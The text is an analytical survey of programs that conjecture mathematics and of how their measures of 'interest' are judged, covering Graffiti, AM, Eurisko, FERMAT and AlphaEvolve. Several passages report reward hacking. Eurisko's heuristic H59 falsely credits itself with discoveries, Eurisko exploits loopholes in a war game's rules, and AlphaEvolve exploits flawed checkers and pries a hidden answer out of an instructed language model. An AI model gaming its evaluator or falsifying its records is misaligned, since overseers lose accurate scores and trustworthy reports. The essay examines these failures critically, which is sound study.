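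Conjectures from so little data are less impressive when judged by whether they are new and true. Larson and Van Cleemput also asked for upper bounds on the domination number, the size of the smallest set of points such that every point outside the set is joined by a line to a point in it. With only four graphs in its collection, the program conjectured that the domination number is at most the matching number, which is true but well known. After they removed the matching number from the invariants, the program made three more conjectures, one of which was false for a graph of 24 points. In the next round, a single graph of 201 points refuted four conjectures.

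The third conclusion draws partly on an experiment that produced too many conjectures for an expert to consider seriously. The program searched for bounds on the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, and after repeated rounds it had 200 counterexamples and 71 conjectures. The Dalmatian test limits the number of conjectures to the number of stored objects, but each counterexample is stored and so raises the limit. Larson and Van Cleemput then narrowed the list with a more specific question, based on the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time and is equivalent to an error of at most √*x* ln *x*. They kept only the conjectures that gave at least as tight a bound for every *x* from 3 to 1,000,000, and three remained.

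As for the fourth, neither researcher specialized in number theory or matrix theory, but they could generate conjectures in both. Judging the results still took expertise. The 24-point counterexample came from the graph theorist Ryan Pepper, and the 201-point one from Stephen Hedetniemi, a co-author of the standard reference on domination.

The mathematician Barry Mazur suggested putting published theorems on the program's list of bounds before it starts, to stop it from rediscovering known results. Every new conjecture must then give a better bound than all of those theorems for at least one stored object. Larson and Van Cleemput tried this with lower bounds on the independence number. They entered four known bounds, but the literature contains at least 50 of one kind or another, so the program could still rediscover bounds they had left out.

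A list of theorems also doesn't make the new conjectures true. One was that, for a class of especially hard graphs, the independence number is at least twice the matching number minus twice the maximum degree. This held for every such graph with up to ten points. But two 7-cycles joined by a line are a counterexample. Their matching number is 7 and their maximum degree is 3, so the independence number should be at least 8, but it is 6.

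### TxGraffiti and its successors

TxGraffiti, which Randy Davila has developed since about 2016, uses optimisation to find bounds. Given a table of graphs and their invariants, it finds the linear formula that fits a target invariant most closely without crossing it. Davila's *The Optimist* (2024) explains that TxGraffiti ranks conjectures by touch number, the number of graphs for which the two sides are equal. In the table above, *n* − minimum degree has a touch number of 2 because it is exact for the triangle and the star, while the first two bounds are exact only for the star. TxGraffiti also uses a version of the Dalmatian test to remove conjectures that follow from others.

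One of its conjectures was that the independence number of a regular graph is at most its matching number. The two are equal for the triangle and the 5-cycle. The bound can fail for graphs that aren't regular, such as the star with four leaves, which has independence number 4 and matching number 1. Davila and colleagues list this conjecture among nine that were later proved. In July 2025 they published four others, the oldest from 2016, that no one had managed to prove or refute. Davila's collaborators worked on dozens of conjectures, probably hundreds, and helped shape the program's criteria for relevance.

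TxGraffiti's successor, *Graffiti3*, is designed to produce a small library of conjectures with little repetition. A language model can suggest new quantities for its conjectures, but the program checks every statement against the data.

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) built on this program and checked conjectures against far more material, testing them on 348,207 graphs and comparing them with 559 known relations. Its system can also recognise some conjectures that only combine known results. For example, if a quantity is known to be at most *a* and also at most *b*, a conjecture that it is at most their average adds nothing.

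Even so, 6,522 conjectures survived. Pastorek examined the 100 with the highest touch numbers and classified 49 as rediscoveries. Two more followed from stronger survivors, and one included an unnecessary condition. The other 48 were not known to be trivial or false. Selecting for high touch numbers may well favour rediscoveries, because the simple bounds that are most often exact are also the ones people are likely to have found first. Some survivors were true by definition, such as the statement that a graph with radius at most *k* is connected, since only connected graphs have a radius. Pastorek proved two of the better survivors with short arguments and judged neither to be deep.

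False conjectures remain common too. In *Graffiti3Loop*, Hu, Douglas and colleagues selected 330 machine-made conjectures and had AI agents try to settle them with human guidance. They obtained 17 proofs and 25 disproofs, all checked in the proof language Lean. Computation produced counterexamples to another 85, so at least a third of the selection was false. The remaining 203 were still likely to be true after a limited search.

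Mathematicians also still work on the older lists of conjectures. DeLaViña's own program, Graffiti.pc, dates from 2001, and *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves the program's conjectures 141, 142 and 143.

### Formulas for constants

The Ramanujan Machine searches for formulas for constants such as π and *e*. It calculates the value of a candidate formula to many digits and keeps the formula if they match the constant's. A long match is strong evidence that the formula is true. The results attracted wide interest, but critics complained that many were already known or easy to derive.

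A related project, *The Ramanujan Library* (2024), labels its formulas as new or known. One labeled new is a continued fraction, made of fractions nested endlessly inside one another, with the value 2/(2*G* − 1), where *G* is Catalan's constant, about 0.916. Another, labeled known, has the value 2/(6*G* − 3), exactly a third of that. A reader can't tell from the digits alone whether the new formula is a real addition or a rearrangement of something familiar.

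Graffiti's conjectures were bounds, which are easier to compare than formulas for π because a program can measure how much tighter one bound is than another. Two correct formulas for π give the same number, so a program would need some other standard, such as how quickly they converge, to rank one above the other.

### Information without importance

The Dalmatian test guarantees that a new bound adds information about at least one stored object, relative to the bounds already on the list, but that information can still be trivial. Larson and Van Cleemput's program conjectured that the domination number of a graph is at least 1 divided by its radius, which is obvious because every graph has a domination number of at least 1. The conjecture still added information because another bound on the list, the radius minus 1, gives 0 for a graph of radius 1, where the trivial bound gives the correct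 value, 1.

An improvement for a single peculiar graph also passes the test, even if no one cares about that graph or the quantity in question. Larson and Van Cleemput make a similar complaint about HR's result that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. They think this contributes to research only if someone already wants to know when those quantities are prime. In their view, there is no external criterion for the value of mathematical research, and the only way to judge it is to ask the people who do and use mathematics.

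That standard favours questions people have already asked, and the harmonic index shows that it can undervalue a new idea. But it allows comparisons that the Dalmatian test doesn't. For example, an efficient way to compute the independence number would also give efficient methods for a huge range of other hard problems. Finding an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) would settle a question that is over 2,000 years old, but Larson and Van Cleemput expect it would have far fewer consequences.

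## Did high scores in the early programs mean real discoveries?

AM gave higher scores to the concepts that Lenat, who wrote the program, considered better. His draft thesis chapter *Evaluating AM* (1976) divides the hundred or so concepts that AM defined into about fifty "winners" and fifty "losers". The losers had far lower worth ratings, and AM ran about half as many tasks on each. But Lenat had also written the rules behind the ratings, so the agreement may only show that the rules reflected his taste.

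His counts varied too. A second draft chapter, *Results* (1976), dated six weeks later, estimates 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losing ones. That raises the share worth having from a half to two thirds, perhaps because he was counting different runs.

### The dispute over AM

In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected to how Lenat had explained AM. They complained that much AI research built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They used AM as an example because its techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Other researchers couldn't build on the results if they couldn't tell what had produced them.

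Lenat conceded some sloppiness and said he strongly agreed with the moral. The 242 heuristics in his thesis were only about 150 in the code because he had merged rules that worked together, and some of the merged rules were very big. He maintained that the control structure worked as described and that the complexity was in the rules. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a big enough rule could contain most of the steps of a discovery, and a one-sentence summary of the rule wouldn't show that.

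Lenat at first credited AM's success to its heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, later put more weight on the programming language, Lisp. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) illustrates the argument with AM's definition of a set of sets, a two-line program that checks whether something is a set whose elements are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Many basic mathematical ideas are this short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

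The argument also explains why AM produced a smaller share of good concepts as it ran. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200. Lenat had the same trouble when he tried to use AM's methods to improve heuristics, many of which had conditions or actions over a page long. The results were terrible until he split the code into smaller pieces, cutting the average length from 60 lines to 3.

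If useful concepts are so common among short Lisp programs, the heuristics may have mattered little. Lenat's experiments in *Results* partly test this. When AM chose at random among its top 20 or so tasks, major discoveries took about three times as long. Giving all the starting concepts the same worth had a similar effect, and AM still made mostly the same discoveries in the same order. But when he also let AM choose at random from every task it had ever proposed, it slowed by at least a couple of orders of magnitude. So AM needed at least a rough ranking of its tasks.

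These experiments didn't test the heuristics that proposed the tasks. Lenat decided against removing heuristics systematically, and removing all of them would have proved little, because AM would have had nothing to do. A fairer test would compare AM with a program that made random changes to the same Lisp definitions, but neither draft chapter reports such a comparison.

### What the user contributed

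The list of tasks in *Results* shows that the user helped AM during its best run, although the chapter states that AM received no help. AM had to prompt the user for a good way to calculate square roots, and the user also supplied methods for finding factorisations and divisors.

The user also named many of the concepts. AM had an operation that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so any list of three elements became T, T, T. Lenat renamed the resulting collections of T's "Numbers". Haase, who partly reimplemented AM, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the program had only produced a set of tokens, and that Lenat's name supplied the connection to number. AM used this operation only once. Haase blames its design, since it recognised only a few kinds of similarity between lists and couldn't do anything more with its own output.

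The names Lenat gave concepts could influence AM's search as well as the reader. A forum thread, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, quotes an AM rule that raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned. If renaming a concept counted as mentioning it, Lenat also pushed AM to pursue a famous idea whenever he recognised it and gave it its usual name.

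### Why rediscovery is weak evidence

AM's most famous results, including prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, were already known. A program that finds them without being told about them may have good judgement, but there are other possible explanations.

AM's heuristics may already have contained the answers in some form. *Evaluating AM* describes them as "like compiled hindsight", because Lenat had taken them from the practice of mathematicians who knew where the subject led. He later acknowledged that each rule might seem obvious and general only because it encoded some known mathematics, though he strongly believed this wasn't so. The starting concepts may also have helped. AM began with the idea of a "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once, which is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum. For this reason Lenat attached little significance to AM's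 discovery of arithmetic.

Readers also pick out what they recognise. The run in *Results*, perhaps AM's best, includes the conjecture that if a product is a perfect square, the numbers multiplied must be perfect squares too. This is false, since 2 × 8 = 16, but AM had found only a few examples and accepted it. Lenat noted that the mistake did AM no harm. A reader who didn't already know number theory could not easily have told this conjecture from the true ones.

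Rediscovery is better evidence if the programmer fixes the rules before choosing the test. Lenat came close to this when he gave AM about twenty concepts from plane geometry, such as points, angles and triangles, without adding any heuristics. AM found congruent and similar triangles, and it kept returning to a relation Lenat called "timberline", in which two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel. The heuristics therefore had some use outside set theory, although Lenat spent ten hours designing the new concepts and another ten inserting and debugging them.

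AM also once scored a topic higher than Lenat would have, and the score turned out to be right. The topic was numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat "knew" that primes were far more valuable and disliked the time AM was spending on the opposite extreme. AM then found a regularity in how these numbers factorise, and Lenat developed a small theory about them by hand. Only later did he learn that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. AM's result was not new, but Lenat can't have steered the program towards it by recognising it.

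### Tests from outside the program

By 1983 Lenat thought a discovery program should use the same methods to make discoveries in several fields and should make at least a few useful discoveries that were new to humanity. He judged that AM had not done these things well. Others looked for evidence that didn't depend on the opinion of a program's author.

HR's developers could check whether a sequence their program had invented was already in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and an outside editor had to approve any new entry. But the encyclopedia exists so that people can look sequences up, and it includes many that hardly anyone studies. A new entry shows that a sequence is well defined and was missing from the encyclopedia, but it doesn't show that the sequence matters. The sequence may not even be new, as HR's developers learned when the refactorable numbers turned up in earlier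 work. The test also can't be used for results that don't produce a sequence, such as most of Graffiti's inequalities.

Papers by other people are stronger evidence of interest, because the writers chose to spend time on the problem. Graffiti does well by this measure, although many of the papers refuted its conjectures and Fajtlowicz had promoted the conjectures himself. Papers take years to appear, and fields with more researchers produce more of them. The papers' subject also matters. AM attracted plenty of attention, but Ritchie, Hanna and Haase were interested in how the program worked rather than in the mathematics it had produced.

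In 1999 the computer scientist Raúl Valdés-Pérez proposed that scientific discovery means generating knowledge that is novel, interesting, plausible and intelligible. These criteria help show where a result falls short. AM's numbers with many divisors are intelligible and plausible, and Ramanujan evidently found them interesting, but they weren't novel because he had studied them 61 years earlier. However, the criteria don't include a way to measure interest, and they apply to the result regardless of who did the work. A person could pick one good conjecture from among a thousand bad ones and present a result that met all four criteria.

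### Eurisko's own count

Lenat began Eurisko in 1976 to overcome AM's shortage of heuristics. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so the heuristics could modify each other and create new ones.

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat reports that human inspection confirmed these ratings. He doesn't report a similar inspection of the 800 or so that it rejected, so we can't tell how many good concepts it rejected.

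Eleven of the 200 were new heuristics that Lenat considered valuable. One was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse function if the program was going to use it even once. Eurisko derived this from experience with multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding all the factorisations of a number, which is slow. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested either that so many great minds had explored elementary mathematics that little remained to find by simple methods, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

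Eurisko's clearest success outside its own scoring was a minor one in programming. Lisp has a quick test, EQ, for whether two values are the same object in memory, and a more thorough one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko tried running EQ first to speed up EQUAL. This worked, to Lenat's surprise, because of a small bug in that version of Lisp, which was soon fixed. Eurisko also tried replacing EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most replacements introduced bugs, since separate lists can have the same contents.

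### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson gives a slightly different account, in which the heuristic searched for the concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their creator.

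In either version, the conjectures or concepts may have been good, but H59 had contributed nothing to them. It could still be rewarded because Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the discoveries credited to them and let any heuristic edit those credits.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Such a layer has to protect the records as well as the scoring formula, because H59 got its score without changing the formula.

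H59 was easy to notice because its score was so high. A heuristic that credited itself with only one conjecture in ten might have received a respectable score and gone unnoticed. Another faulty heuristic removed itself. Its rule was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, where other people kept score. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament for the game Traveller, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules took up over a hundred pages, players chose about 50 features for each ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 concepts. The program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them (about 10,000, according to Johnson) and turned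 the results into new design rules.

Most players entered about 20 large, agile ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. Eurisko won the tournament and won again in 1982 under new rules.

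Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules and little that would apply to real naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko exploited this by designing ships that needed 99 people and giving them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

Another design was a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko found it when a lifeboat kept surviving round after round once the rest of its fleet was gone. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko began to lose, it could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and then start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

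### Doubts about the story

Lenat looked through Eurisko's results every morning, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. One participant in the forum thread suspects that even 40% is too generous. Another suggests that the win is better evidence about the game than about Eurisko, because the choice of fleets largely decided the battles and anyone who could simulate thousands of battles would have had a great advantage. One proposal in the thread is to test this by trying to match Eurisko's fleet with standard methods.

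The story has also changed in the retelling. In his 1983 paper, Lenat looks forward to that year's tournament. A year later he told Johnson that he had withdrawn because the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again. The forum thread describes this as a ban. A hobbyist's blog post, *Note to Self* (2025), describes the episode as drifting into "legend and folklore".

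The list of the winning fleet reproduced in the thread does match Lenat's report of 96 ships, 75 of them of one main type. But none of the crew sizes on the list is 101, so the crew loophole may belong to the 1982 fleet or to a design that Lenat didn't enter.

For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check much of this, because he kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that the code for both programs had been found in an archive of Stanford's computer files. Another user has since run Eurisko with almost no changes. Repeating the tournament result would be harder, because the code doesn't contain the choices Lenat made each morning.

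### Two ways to get an undeserved score

The high scores of H59 and the fleets were both misleading, for different reasons. H59 falsified the records used to calculate its worth. If Lenat had restored the true list of discoverers and recalculated, that worth would have collapsed. The fleets' victories would survive any recount, because Eurisko followed the rules and the referees applied them correctly, but the rules were a flawed model of naval warfare.

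Lenat wanted the fleets to win the tournament, and they did, so they succeeded by his standard. If a navy had commissioned the same work to learn about ship design, the 101-person crew would have been worthless to it despite the excellent score. H59 would have been worthless for either purpose.

The two problems also need different remedies. Protected code stops a program from altering its own score, but neither protected code nor held-out battles under the same rules would have made a difference to the fleets. Someone would have had to try the designs under different rules, or show them to a person who knew about ships, to expose the problem. Agents in 2026 have exploited both kinds of weakness.

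Correcting the model is also harder than protecting the score. After 1981 the organisers banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. But the new rules also had loopholes, and Eurisko won in 1982 with ships that had no armour and were mostly very fast. The organisers could tell something was wrong because they knew what a sensible fleet looked like. In a field where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like, researchers might mistake a similar result for a breakthrough.

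## Can a machine learn what is interesting?

AM, HR and Graffiti used hand-written measures of interest, so each measure reflected its designer's view of what matters in mathematics. Later researchers have tried to avoid this by rewarding an agent for learning anything at all, searching for the scoring rule that leads to the most discoveries, or training models to copy human judgement.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

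An agent that explores without a task needs some reason to choose one action over another. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes his first approach, from 1990, which rewarded the agent for errors in predicting what it would observe next. Larger errors earned larger rewards, on the assumption that a large error means there is something left to learn.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails when some of what it observes is random. Suppose an agent can watch either a pendulum or a series of coin tosses. At first it predicts both badly. With practice it predicts the pendulum almost perfectly and stops earning reward for watching it. Its guesses about the coin are still wrong half the time after a million tosses, so it earns the most reward by watching the coin forever. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after a screen full of static.

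In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the improvement in the agent's predictions. The agent then gets no reward for predicting the coin, because practice doesn't help, but it gets rewarded for predicting the pendulum as long as its predictions keep improving.

He later restated the idea in terms of compression. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so an agent can measure what it has learned by the number of bits it saves. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 positions of falling objects at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. It then finds a law of motion that takes 500 bits to state and leaves 4 bits of measurement error for each position. The new description takes 4,500 bits, so the reward is 15,500. Another thousand positions that fit the same law earn nothing, because the agent can already compress them equally well. The total has to include the law's 500 bits, since otherwise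 the agent could copy all the data into its "law" and appear to save everything.

Schmidhuber defines interestingness as *dB*/*dt*, where *B* is how far a particular observer can compress the data at time *t*. A dark room and a screen of static are both boring by this definition, because the observer has nothing left to learn about the room and can never learn to compress the static. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, but a short program generates them all, so they could be very interesting to an agent that can find that program.

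This falls short as a standard for research because an agent that knew no physics would earn a large reward for rediscovering Newton's law of gravity. The number of bits saved also doesn't measure importance. A pattern in years of temperature readings from a data centre could save far more bits than a discovery about a disease with twelve known patients.

The reward also comes too late to help an agent choose its next project, because the agent must learn before it can count the saved bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that an agent needs a forecast of progress instead. Training a model to make such forecasts is hard because what is interesting changes as the agent learns, and a single training example may require a full training run. In an idealised setting, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough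 falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and their experiments on three simple computing systems are consistent with this. A research agent that followed this rule would quickly abandon stagnant topics, including any that needed only one new idea to progress.

### Learning a measure from its results

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues judge a measure of interest by what a program discovers when it uses that measure. Their system FERMAT, described in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, builds on HR's production rules and treats the growth of a mathematical theory as a decision process with three main parts:

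- The state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links from each item to those built from it.
- An action adds to the graph or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine rules make definitions and four make conjectures, for example that one definition implies another or that nothing satisfies a definition. A theorem prover then attempts a proof or disproof.
- The reward is 1 if the new item is on a list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise.

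The number theory list has 180 entries from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 entries about a finite field with 27 elements, a number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Most actions bring no reward, so the reward alone does little to help a program choose its next step. The program therefore also uses a measure of interest, a short Python function that takes an item and the current graph and returns a number. A fixed procedure uses these numbers to decide what to build on.

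Tsoukalas and colleagues find good functions with an evolutionary method called EvoAbstract. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best functions so far and writes new variants. FERMAT tries each variant in 16 runs and scores it by the average reward. This continues for 64 rounds in four separate populations. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful code from the best functions and adds it to a library for later variants. An older method, FunSearch, does the same without the library.

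The table gives the average number of listed items found in one-minute runs from three starting points. The first starting point has only zero, the successor function ("add one") and equality, and the second also has basic arithmetic.

| Measure of interest | Zero and successor | Basic arithmetic | 27-element field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
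| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average function | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved functions beat all the hand-written ones. With basic arithmetic, EvoAbstract found 2.8 times as many listed items as HR's best measure, comprehensibility, did. It is much less clear that the library helps. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one start, by 1.57 items, and its scores there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs. From the other two starts, it improved faster at first but then fell behind, apparently because the library kept the model working with familiar patterns.

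The comparison is somewhat unfair to HR because its users could choose the weights to suit their purpose. Tsoukalas and colleagues' printed formula for novelty also gives a higher score to a concept that shares its examples with many others, the opposite of HR's rule. If their code follows the formula, the poor result for novelty is not evidence against HR's version.

Some of the evolved code resembles HR's measures. One piece compares the number of examples with the number of non-examples, much as applicability does. Another, which HR did not have, rewards concepts built with a variety of rules. The best functions also scored equality too highly, which led to many redundant or vacuous statements. Learning the measure therefore did not get rid of trivial results.

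The main weakness is that the reward counts only rediscovery, which was already weak evidence that AM had good judgement. HR's refactorable numbers would get no reward unless the textbook happened to include them. Any concept new to mathematics would also get none, and the time spent on it would lower the score. The list also gives Goldbach's conjecture the same reward as the fact that every number divides itself.

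Hindsight could also enter through the language model, since it was trained on plenty of number theory. But the functions that GPT-4o wrote without evolution did little better than random choice, so the model's knowledge alone can't explain the results. More seriously, the final scores use the same list that guided the evolution. A fairer test would evolve functions on one branch of mathematics and score them on another. Even on that same list, the best average was 24 of 180 entries, and few of them were conjectures.

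### Copying human ratings

Human judgement could provide a target that isn't limited to a list of old results. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested how well language models reproduce human judgements of interest. They asked 63 people recruited online to rate school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each person rated 10 of the 18 problems and had to think about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

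The models' average ratings agreed well with people's. *R*², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human sample, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did. But there were only 18 problems, and two of them were controls, including "What is 28 + 13?". If the controls were included in the correlation, they probably raised it, since hardly anyone would find that sum interesting.

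Models trained to reason at length before answering also linked interest to difficulty more closely than people did. Their ratings of the two had an *R*² of 0.9 or more, compared with 0.47 for a typical person, so an agent guided by one of these models might simply choose hard problems. Most models also failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion, although pooling four of them reproduced it. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, while most models chose only one or two points on it in 50 attempts.

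Models agreed least with people on problems written by machines, which are the kind a research agent would have to judge. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants. People found the problems fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63. The model that agreed best with them had a correlation of only 0.336 (*R*² = 0.11), which could easily be due to chance. A model that predicts people's ratings of human work may therefore be poor at judging its own or another model's work.

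Some systems already rely on a language model's judgment of what is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) describes a method for training agents on many skills, in which a language model picks tasks that are worthwhile as well as learnable. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models also invent the tasks and write the code for them. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting enough to add.

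This resembles Graffiti's requirement that a new bound improve on the earlier ones, but it relies on a model's opinion instead of an inequality that anyone can check. Two models might disagree about whether a task is worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice but doubt how far it will extend. A task that would teach a person a lot may teach an AI system very little, and in a field that nobody has explored there is no human judgement to copy.

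### Predicting which research will succeed

Experimental results are a firmer target than opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a chatbot, and asked which had done better on most benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from conference papers and gave it a tool for searching earlier literature. The trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs, compared with about 52% before training. They presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better method both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

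The comparison with human experts is less decisive. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times and the system was right 29 times. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than they would spend actually deciding what to work on. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs made up of an unpublished idea and an existing method. A judge that picked one from each pair at random, and kept its choice when the order changed, would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

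New methods usually beat old ones in published papers, so a model could score well by spotting which method is newer, but Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts. For 34 of them, including a preference for more complex ideas, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

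*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results can match or beat much larger ones at this kind of forecast. Its experiments can't yet show whether the forecasts help anyone choose ideas. A correct forecast also doesn't make an idea interesting, because a model could correctly predict which of two familiar methods will perform better even if the result would teach nobody anything new.

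Citations come closer to measuring interest, because they show that other researchers used or discussed the work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper had more citations. They then tested their best model on other measures of success, again showing each pair in both orders.

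| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model had learned something that carries over to later papers and to reviewers' opinions. It also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched for topic, or for author and institution, so it wasn't just picking fashionable subjects or famous names. But GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, getting 11 fewer pairs right out of 1,000 than the trained model. And important work can go years without many citations, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

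They then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. The model wrote several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models compared the new ideas with ones from the same model before training, and rated the new ideas better for 81.5% of the papers.

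A control experiment makes this less impressive. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the new ideas still won for 73% of the papers, where 50% would mean no improvement. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without any citation data. Some of the gain may reflect a style that language models in general prefer, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

### How strong search exploits an evaluator

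Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write variations on a program, scores them with a fixed evaluator, and starts the next round from the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It also repeatedly found ways to score well without solving the problem.

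One problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can have, given the share of its pairs of nodes that are linked. Mathematicians had already proved the answer, a curve that gives the minimum for every share. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a chart. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on such a part passes below the curve, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible and achieved an area smaller than the area under the true curve.

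Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits they could prove from each network. The score could then never beat the true answer, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the error because they already knew the best possible score.

Another problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, recalls in *math discovery at scale* that the first checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. AlphaEvolve could therefore cheat by placing four corners very close together. If they are within a millionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a millionth. After the team changed the score to penalise very short sides, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same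 distance from it, but none with four.

A correct checker can still test too few cases. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a program that worked on a square grid of any size but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36 by 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of these grids, but one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes. Scoring the programs on a sample of other sizes would have revealed the problem.

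Georgiev and colleagues found that the search sometimes favoured stable, trivial solutions, and that avoiding them required a cleverly designed checker.

The case most relevant to learned judges was a guessing game in which AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. Some questions led the model to give the answer away, for instance by naming the function 1/(*x* + 6) while discussing whether it was periodic. The best programs became those that extracted the answer fastest. The team then restricted the model to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leaks, but its answers were often wrong.

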